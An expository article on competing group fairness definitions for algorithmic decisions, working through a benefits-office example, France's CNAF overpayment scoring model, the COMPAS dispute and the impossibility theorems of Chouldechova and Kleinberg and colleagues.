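# Competing definitions of algorithmic fairness and how advocacy groups, industry bodies and public institutions use them

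## What a fairness definition compares

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions made with the help of computer models treat people, and groups of people, fairly. Public authorities use such models to choose which benefit claims to investigate and which defendants to hold before trial. Employers and banks use them to sort job applicants and borrowers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the term covers ordinary questions of fairness that arise when someone relies on a machine learning model, and has no special moral meaning.

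In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Raghavan (2024) observes that "fair" has no precise meaning, citing university admissions, where some people regard affirmative action as the only way to ensure fairness and others regard it as inherently unfair. Many computer scientists have responded by writing formal definitions that compare some measure of a model's performance across groups, such as women and men. Raghavan calls this approach group fairness. Understanding it requires some knowledge of how a model produces a decision and how analysts count the results.

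### From records to a decision

Analysts usually build such a model from records of past cases with known outcomes. They look for characteristics that went together with the outcome, give each one a weight, and then apply the weights to a new person's record. The result is a score, usually an estimate of the person's chance of the outcome.

*Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), published by France's family benefits agency, CNAF, describes one such model, which local offices have used since January 2026 to help them choose which household files to check for overpayments. The agency pays benefits to 13.8 million households and calculates a score for each of them every month. The model uses logistic regression, in which each characteristic multiplies the odds of the outcome by a fixed factor. For example, a household that receives more than €250 a month of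 the in-work benefit has 2.7 times the odds of an otherwise identical household that receives none. If the second household had a 10 per cent risk (odds of 1 to 9), the first would have a risk of about 23 per cent. Earnings of at least twice the minimum wage halve the odds.

An office can turn scores into decisions by setting a threshold and flagging only the claims whose scores reach it, which *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes as common practice. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let r be the chance that a claim contains an error, w the loss from investigating a correct claim, and m the loss from missing an error. Flagging the claim has an expected loss of (1 − r) × w, and ignoring it has an expected loss of r × m, so flagging is better when r is greater than w / (w + m). *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a standard textbook by Barocas,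 Hardt and Narayanan (2023), begins with the case in which both mistakes are equally bad, which puts the threshold at one half. If a needless investigation is three times as bad as a missed error, the threshold rises to three quarters. Statistics cannot supply w and m, so someone has to judge, for example, how bad it is to investigate a family that reported its income correctly.

CNAF's inspectors work from a list of files in descending order of score, with no fixed threshold. They also consider other factors, including how to plan an efficient round of home visits. The more checks they carry out, the lower the effective cut-off score.

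### The label and what it stands for

Researchers call the outcome in the past records the label. The model predicts this label, which may differ from what its users care about.

The label in the French system is an overpayment of at least €600 in total that ran for at least six months, whatever the cause. It therefore covers more than fraud, which requires intent. In 2024, when CNAF used an earlier model with the same label, 7 per cent of the checks that came from the score ended in a finding of fraud. The label also leaves out underpayments, although these account for a quarter of the sums that the agency's checks correct. CNAF's reason is that about 60 per cent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 per cent of underpayments. This is a defensible choice for an agency with few inspectors, and the model's weights depend on it.

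Other substitutions are less visible. Barocas and colleagues list arrests as a stand-in for crime, sales for job performance and grades for academic success. An employer trying to predict who will be a "good employee" may use performance reviews, and the model then reproduces whatever prejudices managers brought to them. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a model widely used in American health care to pick out patients for additional help. Its label was the cost of a patient's care, which its users treated as a measure of illness. Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients, so at any given score they were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing that gap would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

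A model can predict its label accurately and still mislead about what its makers meant it to predict. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) therefore proposes a separate statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts what they intended. Failing the test suggests a fault in how the makers framed the problem, regardless of the results of a fairness evaluation.

Labels can also be missing. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants one. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decisions where the true outcome is seen only for the people accepted, and considers using another model to estimate the missing outcomes. Any fairness measure that uses outcomes then depends partly on those estimates. CNAF avoids much of this problem by checking 6,000 files a year at random, and it built its current model on two years of those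 checks. If it had used only files that inspectors already thought suspicious, it would have known little about everyone else.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose that a benefits office screens 1,000 claims from each of two groups. In group A, 400 claims contain errors. The office flags 400 claims for investigation, and 300 of those contain errors. In group B, 200 claims contain errors. The office flags 200, and 150 of those contain errors. The office later examines all 2,000 claims, so it also knows which of the unflagged ones contain errors.

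Subtraction gives the remaining numbers. Analysts set them out in a confusion matrix, a table of what the system predicted against what was true:

| | Group A: flagged | Group A: not flagged | Group B: flagged | Group B: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim contains an error | 300 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Claim is correct | 100 | 500 | 50 | 750 |

The four cells are true positives (flagged claims that contain an error), false positives (flagged claims that are correct), false negatives (unflagged claims that contain an error) and true negatives (unflagged claims that are correct). "Positive" means only that the system predicted the outcome. Here a positive prediction leads to an investigation, but in a hiring system that predicts good employees it might lead to a job offer.

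The table conveniently reduces everything to two kinds of mistake, but this loses information. As *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) acknowledges, the table does not distinguish a small misclassification from a large one. In the French system, an overpayment of €600 and one of €6,000 each count as one yes, provided each lasted at least six months.

The counts also give each group's base rate and selection rate. The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome, which is 40 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. The selection rate is the share that receives a given decision, in this case a flag, and is also 40 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B. The two rates match only because, in each group, the number of wrong flags happens to equal the number of missed errors. A stricter or looser threshold would change the selection rates but not the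 base rates.

Unequal base rates are common in practice. In CNAF's random sample, 18 per cent of all files had a large, long-running overpayment. The rate was 42 per cent among households that received more than €250 a month of the in-work benefit, and 4 per cent among those with earnings of at least twice the minimum wage. The agency attributes much of this difference to the rules for the in-work benefit, which require households to declare many kinds of income every quarter and so create more chances for error. A base rate therefore reflects both people and the system they have to deal with, and does not show who is to blame.

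An applicant from group A could call the imaginary office unfair because it investigated twice as many people from group A as from group B, including twice as many who had done nothing wrong. The office could reply that group A's claims contained twice as many errors. Both are right about the table, but they disagree about which people to compare. The 100 applicants in group A whom the office wrongly flagged can be counted as a share of the 1,000 it screened, the 600 whose claims were correct, or the 400 it flagged, and the comparison with group B depends on which total is used. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) divides error rates into those calculated among people who share a true outcome and those calculated among people who share a prediction. The main group definitions of fairness require equal selection rates, equal error rates, or flags that mean the same thing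 in each group.

On another view, no comparison can settle whether a system is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes complaints about how one person or group fares compared with another from complaints that someone has received less than they are due, regardless of how others fare. A claimant investigated because of a score that is inaccurate, or that nobody will explain, may have the second kind of complaint even if the office treats every group equally badly.

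### Protected characteristics and two kinds of discrimination

So far A and B could be any two groups. The dispute mostly concerns groups that share a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Legislators chose these traits because of a history of unjustified treatment. Barocas and colleagues show that in the United States the list differs between statutes. The main employment law covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while the credit law adds age, marital status and receipt of public assistance. French law has 26 criteria, including place of residence and vulnerability due to a person's economic situation. Two analysts can reach different verdicts on the same system if one compares only racial groups and the other compares rich with poor.

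American law has two main ideas of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as rejecting a job candidate because she is a woman. It roughly matches the everyday idea of intentional discrimination.

Disparate impact concerns a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than another, even if nobody intended that result. The difference alone does not make the rule unlawful, because the employer or lender may be able to justify the rule. If A and B were racial groups and the office had never recorded anyone's race, a disparate impact argument would start with a fact like the gap between 400 flags and 200.

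Removing a protected characteristic such as sex or race from the data may barely change how a model behaves. Barocas and colleagues point out that many ordinary details, each only slightly related to the characteristic, can together reveal it with high accuracy.

Computer scientists also use the legal terms with altered meanings. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) argues that formal definitions often misrepresent the legal concepts that inspired them. One reason is that a formal definition usually describes the statistics of a model's output, whereas American discrimination law, according to Barocas and colleagues, deals mainly with the process behind a decision.

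### Who takes part in the dispute

Researchers need exact definitions of fairness to prove or test anything about it. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes the usual procedure as picking one metric, computing it on a set of test cases and comparing the result with a fixed cut-off. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which metric is picked. Ferrara thinks this procedure is too crude, partly because chance alone can move a small group's result across the cut-off.

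For advocacy groups, a definition of fairness determines what they have to prove. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of American civil rights organisations, argues in *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* that it is important to be able to challenge the effects of AI systems, because many are too secret or too complex for anyone to detect whether they use protected characteristics. The current US federal government, however, holds that preventing unequal outcomes can itself be discrimination.

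Industry bodies represent companies that make or use these systems, and their members want to know before a product goes on sale which test it will have to pass. IBM, Microsoft and Google have built their own public toolkits for measuring fairness. Raghavan doubts that any such toolkit can serve as a universal minimum standard, because each application is different and even simple measures can conflict.

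A public agency has to choose what to monitor once its system is running. CNAF plans to track whether its checks fall disproportionately on particular populations, using seven of the 26 legal criteria and two other groups that came up in debates over the earlier model, students and the self-employed. This doesn't settle what the figures should be compared with. CNAF accepts that its score directs more checks to low-income households than to better-off ones, but adds that households with no income would face more checks if it picked files at random than they do with the score.

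Courts have to decide whether such an explanation is good enough. In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged CNAF's scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on grounds of data protection and discrimination. *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (ENAR, 2026) reported in January 2026 that ten more had joined. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net contends in its filing that the variables in the new model still amount to direct discrimination, the nearest French counterpart to disparate treatment. CNAF replies that its variables directly touch only one protected criterion, economic situation, and that this is unavoidable because most of the benefits at risk of overpayment depend on income.

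## Equal selection, equal errors and equal meaning of a score

Group fairness criteria fall into three main families, which researchers call independence (equal selection rates), separation (equal error rates) and sufficiency (flags or scores that mean the same thing in every group).

To state these definitions exactly, let G be a person's group, D the decision (1 for a flag, 0 for no flag) and Y the true outcome (1 if the claim contains an error, 0 if it is correct). The vertical bar means "among", so P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the office flags.

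### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity requires the office to flag the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Statisticians call equal selection rates "independence", because knowing a person's group then doesn't help predict the decision. The imaginary benefits office fails this test because it selects 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

Comparing selection rates matters to people who want to know how likely someone from their group is to be investigated, before anyone has looked at the individual claim. The comparison expresses equality of outcomes, the idea that groups should bear burdens such as investigations, and receive benefits such as jobs, in proportion to their size. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* lists simplicity and transparency among its advantages. An outsider can calculate selection rates without knowing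 which claims were really wrong, so *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) considers the comparison suitable where biased measurement makes the label unreliable. A looser version, known in the United States as the four-fifths rule, treats only large gaps as a warning sign.

An office that investigated every claim with an error and no others would flag 400 people in group A and 200 in group B, violating demographic parity without making a mistake. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) regard this as one of two serious flaws in demographic parity. The other is that the criterion places no condition on whom the office selects within each group.

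Suppose the office keeps its 200 flags in group B, of which 150 are right, and achieves parity by picking 200 claims in group A at random. Both selection rates are now 20 per cent. Since 40 per cent of group A's claims contain errors, about 80 of the flags in that group will be right and 120 wrong. The office investigates half as many people in group A as before, but the number investigated over correct claims rises from 100 to about 120.

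Hardt and colleagues point out that such a result can arise unintentionally when a decision maker has little data about one group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) also describes malicious cases, such as an employer who picks unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later. It mentions a milder version in hiring, where some firms interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. An advertiser can likewise show an advertisement to equal shares of two groups but choose only people unlikely to be interested in one of the groups. Demographic parity is therefore too weak to guarantee fair treatment on its own, though a large gap in selection rates can still be harmful.

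One refinement compares only people who are alike in some relevant respect. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give the example of defendants with the same number of prior convictions. Conditional statistical parity would require courts to detain the same share of them whether they are black or white. If L is the factor that counts as legitimate, the requirement for each of its values l is:

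P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B)

Suppose that irregular earnings are a legitimate reason to check a claim, and that 600 people in group A have them but 200 in group B do. An office that flags 60 per cent of claimants with irregular earnings and 10 per cent of the rest will flag 360 + 40 = 400 people in group A and 120 + 80 = 200 in group B. These totals are the same as before but now satisfy conditional parity exactly.

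*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) uses conditional parity and ordinary demographic parity as the two core metrics for its legal analysis. Conditional parity is difficult to apply because someone must decide which factors are legitimate. An employer who demands a degree that the job does not need could show perfect parity among applicants with degrees. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare conditional parity with "blindness", which simply forbids the use of race. They write that blindness does not necessarily reduce racial disparities, and that it is hard to find legitimate factors entirely uncorrelated with race. In their view, conditional parity mitigates both problems.

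### Equal error rates

Separation compares people who have the same true outcome. Its main form is equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced. The following must hold both for y = 1 and for y = 0:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B)

For y = 1, this means equal true positive rates, so the office must catch the same share of erroneous claims in each group. It meets this condition, catching 300 of 400 in group A and 150 of 200 in group B, or 75 per cent of each. For y = 0, the requirement is equal false positive rates. The office does not meet it, because it wrongly flags 100 of the 600 correct claims in group A (16.7 per cent) and 50 of the 800 in group B (6.25 per cent).

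Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, associates these rates with the viewpoint of a defendant, who wants to know the chance of being flagged if innocent. A claimant in group A who reported everything correctly is 2.7 times as likely to be investigated as one in group B. On this view, people who have behaved alike should run the same risk of a mistake. Miconi connects it with Blackstone's legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Someone who agrees may care only about equal false positive rates, the half of equalized odds that Corbett-Davies and colleagues call predictive equality. Predictive equality is a different criterion from predictive parity.

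Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the "advantaged" outcome. In lending, those are the people who would repay, and the criterion requires that the same share of them get a loan in every group. Hardt and colleagues code repayment as Y = 1, so this means equal true positive rates.

The choice of which outcome to code as Y = 1 matters when a benefits office uses the same formula, with Y = 1 meaning an error in a claim. Equal true positive rates then show only that the office catches erroneous claims equally often in both groups. The counterparts of reliable borrowers are people who filed correct claims, and the good result for them is to be left alone. This happens to 83.3 per cent of them in group A and 93.75 per cent in group B, so the office satisfies the formula for equal opportunity without giving these people the equal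 chance it is meant to secure.

Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds always permits a perfectly accurate system. Hardt and colleagues also argue that it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker. Both groups must have the same pair of error rates, so a lender whose score works badly for one group can do no better for the other. That gives the lender a reason to collect better data on the first group. A lottery also satisfies equalized odds because it selects everyone with the same probability, so the criterion is useful only alongside an accuracy requirement.

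Biased labels are the hardest case for equalized odds. Suppose inspectors recorded 400 claims in group A as errors and 600 as correct, but 100 of the recorded errors were correct claims that they marked as wrong because they could not read the claimants' foreign documents. Group B's records are accurate. A new system flags 75 per cent of the recorded errors and 10 per cent of the claims recorded as correct in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds according to the records. If it flags the 100 mislabelled claims as often as the other recorded errors, it sends inspectors to 75 people in group A whose correct claims were recorded as errors, as well as 60 whose claims were recorded as correct. The real false positive rate in group A is therefore 135 out of 700, or 19.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in group B. An auditor who used the same records would see no difference.

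*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that American police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. A model that predicts arrests can therefore overstate the risk that black defendants will reoffend. As a practical remedy, the paper describes predicting an outcome less prone to this bias, such as arrest for a violent offence.

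Even with accurate labels, statistics on outcomes, groups and scores cannot always distinguish a lender that seems to be profiling applicants from one that does not. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases in which these statistics are identical. In the first, which looks like profiling, the lender has a measure of financial activity that works equally well for both groups, but makes its score more accurate by adjusting it for the applicant's group, or for a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the second, the lender uses only income, which differs between the groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. Both scores fail equalized odds. Distinguishing the two lenders requires finding out what the inputs mean and how they affect repayment.

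### Equal meaning of a flag or score

An official who receives a flag does not know the true outcome, and needs to know how far to trust the flag. Sufficiency requires it to be equally informative in every group. Once the official has seen the decision or score, the person's group should add nothing to the prediction. For a yes-or-no flag, the usual form is predictive parity:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

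The office passes because 75 per cent of its flags are right in each group (300 of 400 in group A and 150 of 200 in group B). Miconi calls this the judge's viewpoint. According to *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023), the underlying value is that people who receive the same decision should be similarly deserving of it.

*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) notes that some writers also require the absence of a flag to be equally reliable across groups. The office fails this stricter version. Among the claims it did not flag, 100 of 600 in group A contain errors (16.7 per cent), compared with 50 of 800 in group B (6.25 per cent). These percentages match the false positive rates only by coincidence.

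When officials see a score instead of a flag, the corresponding criterion is calibration. Writing S for the score, it requires for every value s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

Calibration within groups is slightly stronger, since it requires both sides to equal s. In both group A and group B, 30 per cent of the claims with a score of 30 per cent must contain errors. The two definitions differ only in how the scores are labelled. If a score of 7 out of 10 means a 60 per cent risk in every group, the developer can satisfy the stronger definition by printing "60 per cent" instead of "7".

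COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, was not calibrated between women and men in Broward County, Florida. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that fewer than half of the women there with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a judge who took the score at face value would treat many women too harshly.

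Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity once an office sets a threshold. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, most flagged people in one group might score near 80 per cent, and most in another near 55 per cent. Flags would then be correct much more often in the first group, even though each score meant the same thing in both.

Requiring calibration may change little, because models trained for accuracy often tend to be approximately calibrated anyway when the data reveal people's groups. Calibrated scores can also be used to discriminate deliberately, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows with a version of redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. A bank that wants to avoid black customers scores applicants only by postcode and ignores their income and credit history. The scores are calibrated because black and white applicants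 within each postcode default equally often, but black applicants get worse scores on average because they more often live where defaults are common.

To put numbers on this, imagine 1,000 applicants of each race and two districts. In the north 10 per cent of applicants default, and in the south 30 per cent do. The south is home to 800 of the black applicants and 200 of the white ones, and the bank refuses everyone there:

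| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a loan | 800 | 200 |
| Default rate among those refused | 30% | 30% |
| Default rate among those accepted | 10% | 10% |
| Refused although they would repay | 560 of 740 (76%) | 140 of 860 (16%) |

The scores are calibrated within groups, and the decisions satisfy even the strict form of predictive parity. The last row shows how much the bank's choice of information disadvantages reliable black borrowers. Comparing error rates would reveal the gap, and examining the unused income data would help explain it.

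The same effect is possible without postcodes. The benefits office could give all 1,000 claims in group A a score of 40 per cent, the group's base rate. That score is calibrated, because 40 per cent of those claims contain errors. With any threshold below 40 per cent, the office would investigate everyone in group A, including the 600 people whose claims contain no errors. An inexperienced developer might produce such a score by accident by leaving out useful information.

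### The same mistakes over different totals

The office made 100 wrong flags in group A and 50 in group B. Besides the false positive rate, there are two common ways to report them.

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. It is 100 out of 400 in one group and 50 out of 200 in the other, or 25 per cent in both. The other flags are correct, so equal false discovery rates mean equal shares of correct flags, which is predictive parity. The rate matters to a manager who does not want to waste inspectors' time, and to a flagged person who wonders how likely the office is to be wrong.

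The false positive share divides the same false positives by the number of people in the whole group, which gives 10 per cent in group A and 5 per cent in group B. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, used a similar measure to examine a welfare model in Amsterdam. It defined false positives as the share of people whom the model incorrectly predicted to have done something wrong. This kind of measure describes how much needless investigation a community undergoes, and the value behind it is that groups should share that burden equally.

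The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of claims that are correct. For group A, this is 16.7 per cent of 60 per cent, or 10 per cent, and for group B, 6.25 per cent of 80 per cent, or 5 per cent. Two groups can therefore be equal on one measure and unequal on the other. If the office wrongly flagged 50 people in each group, the false positive shares would both be 5 per cent, but the false positive rates would be 8.3 per cent in group A and 6.25 per cent in group B. If a report gives a percentage of "false positives" without saying what it is a percentage of, the figure could be any of the three measures.

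### One office, several verdicts

These are the results for the office's original decisions:

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged claims ÷ all claims | 40% | 20% | No |
| True positive rate | Flagged errors ÷ all errors | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ all correct claims | 16.7% | 6.25% | No |
| Share of flags that are right | Flagged errors ÷ all flags | 75% | 75% | Yes |
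| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| Errors among unflagged claims | Missed errors ÷ all unflagged claims | 16.7% | 6.25% | No |
| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ all claims | 10% | 5% | No |

Real data can also produce such mixed results. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, tested one credit classifier against a list of definitions. The classifier failed demographic parity but passed conditional statistical parity and predictive parity.

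An organisation that wanted a favourable verdict could report only the rows marked "Yes". Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, in *Bias and Fairness*, advise starting from social and policy goals before looking for statistics that match them. The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* sets out a procedure for this. Staff first consider which groups a system might harm and how, and then use a "Fairness tree" to select a definition and a metric. Staff still have to use judgement, because choosing a criterion means deciding what kind of inequality is acceptable in a particular setting, as Baumann (2025) argues in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*.

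The three families are also linked by arithmetic. Garg and colleagues start from the share of a group whose claims are both flagged and wrong, which one can calculate in two ways:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G) × P(D = 1 | G) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G) × P(Y = 1 | G)

In each group, the share of flags that are right multiplied by the selection rate equals the true positive rate multiplied by the base rate. Both products are 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 in group A and 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 in group B. The office can alter the first three quantities by changing its model or its threshold, but the base rate depends on the claims themselves. If base rates differ between the groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the office catches no errors.

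## Why the group criteria conflict

When base rates differ between groups, no realistic system can satisfy all the group criteria at once. Researchers proved this in 2016 and 2017, during a public argument over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, sets out the method. Reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. These were the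 results for black and white defendants:

| | Black: higher risk | Black: low risk | White: higher risk | White: low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| Not arrested again | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

COMPAS's mistakes tended to count against black defendants and in favour of white ones. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it rated 45 per cent of black people as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white people. Among those who were arrested again, it rated 28 per cent of black people as low risk, compared with 48 per cent of white people.

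Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, read the same table by column. Of the defendants rated higher risk, 63 per cent of black people and 59 per cent of white people were arrested again, so a judge could trust the rating about equally for both. According to ProPublica's reply, the company called the error rates "of no practical use" to people working in criminal justice. It saw the gap as a natural result of applying unbiased rules to groups with different distributions of scores. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, which now trades as equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias.

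Northpointe took fairness to mean predictive parity, while ProPublica compared people with the same true outcome, which is the idea behind equalized odds. ProPublica also reported that, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. This did not rebut Northpointe's position, because adjusting for later reoffending also compares people with the same outcome.

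Even the journalists confused two error rates when they replied that COMPAS had misclassified 45 per cent of black defendants rated higher risk. That figure is the false positive rate, the share of black defendants not arrested again who had been rated higher risk. The false discovery rate, the share of defendants rated higher risk who were not arrested again, was 37 per cent for black defendants and 41 per cent for white defendants, so on this measure white defendants had the higher error rate.

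The data also contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset included too many reoffenders, and that applying a proper cut-off to the screening dates reduced the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction changes the share of flags that are right, but has little effect on false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. The error therefore affects ProPublica's main finding less than the exact percentages on which Northpointe relied.

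In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) tested both positions on ProPublica's data. COMPAS was roughly calibrated between the races, and it satisfied predictive parity at ProPublica's cut-off and at higher ones. Gaps in error rates remained across the range of cut-offs, including the higher one that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

Psychologists had faced a similar problem decades earlier. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed competing definitions of a fair school or job test and found that no test could satisfy all of them. Calibration is now one of the accepted standards in that field, and Chouldechova notes that people there describe a calibrated test as free from "predictive bias". Northpointe's defence followed this tradition.

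### One equation for the error rates

Chouldechova showed that the gap in COMPAS's error rates was not a coincidence. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses) and PPV its positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct).

As a share of the whole group, the right flags amount to p × (1 − FNR) and the wrong flags to (1 − p) × FPR. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so:

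(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In each group, the imaginary benefits office catches 75 per cent of erroneous claims, and 75 per cent of the claims it flags are erroneous. The last two factors are therefore the same for both groups, at 1/3 and 3/4. The first is 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3 in group A and 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4 in group B. This gives false positive rates of 16.7 per cent in group A and 6.25 per cent in group B, a difference due entirely to the base rates.

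To close this gap, the office could raise group B's false positive rate to 16.7 per cent while still catching 75 per cent of the errors there. Both groups would then have equal error rates. But the office would investigate about 133 people in group B who had done nothing wrong, up from 50, and only 53 per cent of its flags in that group would be right.

Alternatively, the office could cut group A's false positive rate to 6.25 per cent while keeping 75 per cent of flags correct in both groups. It would then flag fewer correct claims in group A, but catch only about 28 per cent of that group's erroneous claims, compared with 75 per cent in group B.

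For yes-or-no decisions, the identity allows one exception to the conflict. If every flag is right, PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. The office could then also miss the same share of errors in each group. A very cautious system that flags a claim only when an error is certain might come close to this, but the claims it doesn't flag would still contain errors more often in group A.

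In the COMPAS data, the base rates of rearrest were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. Suppose the county had used a separate cut-off for each race, and this had given both groups a true positive rate of 62 per cent and a false positive rate of 34 per cent, about midway between the actual figures. By the same arithmetic, 66 per cent of black defendants rated higher risk would have been arrested again, but only 54 per cent of white ones, so judges could no longer have read the rating the same way for everyone.

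Chouldechova uses a simple sentencing rule, in which a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, to show why error rates matter to defendants. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is the added penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an added penalty of one year in prison, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 78 days more on average than white defendants who would not. Real judges do not apply such a rule mechanically, so the example shows only how a gap in false positive rates can lead to a gap in sentences.

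### The theorem for risk scores

Changing the cut-off cannot avoid the conflict, because a version of it already exists in the scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** every score matches the real frequency of the outcome in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
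- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

They proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, a developer could satisfy the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but those scores would be useless for choosing whom to investigate.

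The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of correct claims and y the average score of erroneous ones. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so:

Group A: 600x + 400y = 400

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

Rearranging gives x = 2/3 × (1 − y) for group A and x = 1/4 × (1 − y) for group B. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every erroneous claim must score 100 per cent and every correct one zero. If erroneous claims average 70 per cent in both groups, correct claims must average 20 per cent in group A and 7.5 per cent in group B.

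The proof applies however the scores are produced, including when a caseworker estimates risks by hand. Replacing the algorithm with human judgement would therefore not remove the conflict.

Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend a way of resolving the conflict. Northpointe could use the theorem to argue that calibrated scores made unequal errors unavoidable, and ProPublica could use it to argue that choosing calibration was a decision that harmed people. Which criterion matters more is a moral question that can't be settled mathematically.

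Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a developer can sometimes compromise by keeping calibration and equalising only one kind of error. If the developer cannot improve the score for the group with worse predictions, they have to make predictions worse for the other group. The best method is to pick some of the other group's members at random and replace their scores with that group's base rate.

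In the last example, correct claims have an average score of 20 per cent in group A and 7.5 per cent in group B. To equalise these averages, the office would have to give all 1,000 claimants in group B a score of 20 per cent. The scores would remain calibrated but no longer distinguish correct claims from erroneous ones. The office would have to discard fewer predictions if the gap were smaller, and could not equalise the averages while keeping the scores calibrated if it were larger. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it may be better in practice to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

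### Which combinations are possible

Demographic parity also conflicts with the other two families when base rates differ. Smola and Smola prove that no useful but imperfect score can fully satisfy any two of independence, separation and sufficiency.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate, T, and the same false positive rate, F, so the office flags 0.4T + 0.6F of group A and 0.2T + 0.8F of group B. Demographic parity requires these shares to be equal, which happens only if T equals F, meaning that the office flags erroneous claims no more often than correct ones. Demographic parity and calibration conflict more directly, because calibrated scores must average 40 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B.

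Weaker criteria are easier to satisfy together. Suppose that in each group the office flags 200 claims, of which 150 contain errors. This satisfies demographic parity and the usual form of predictive parity, which applies only to flagged claims. But the office catches 37.5 per cent of the errors in group A and 75 per cent in group B.

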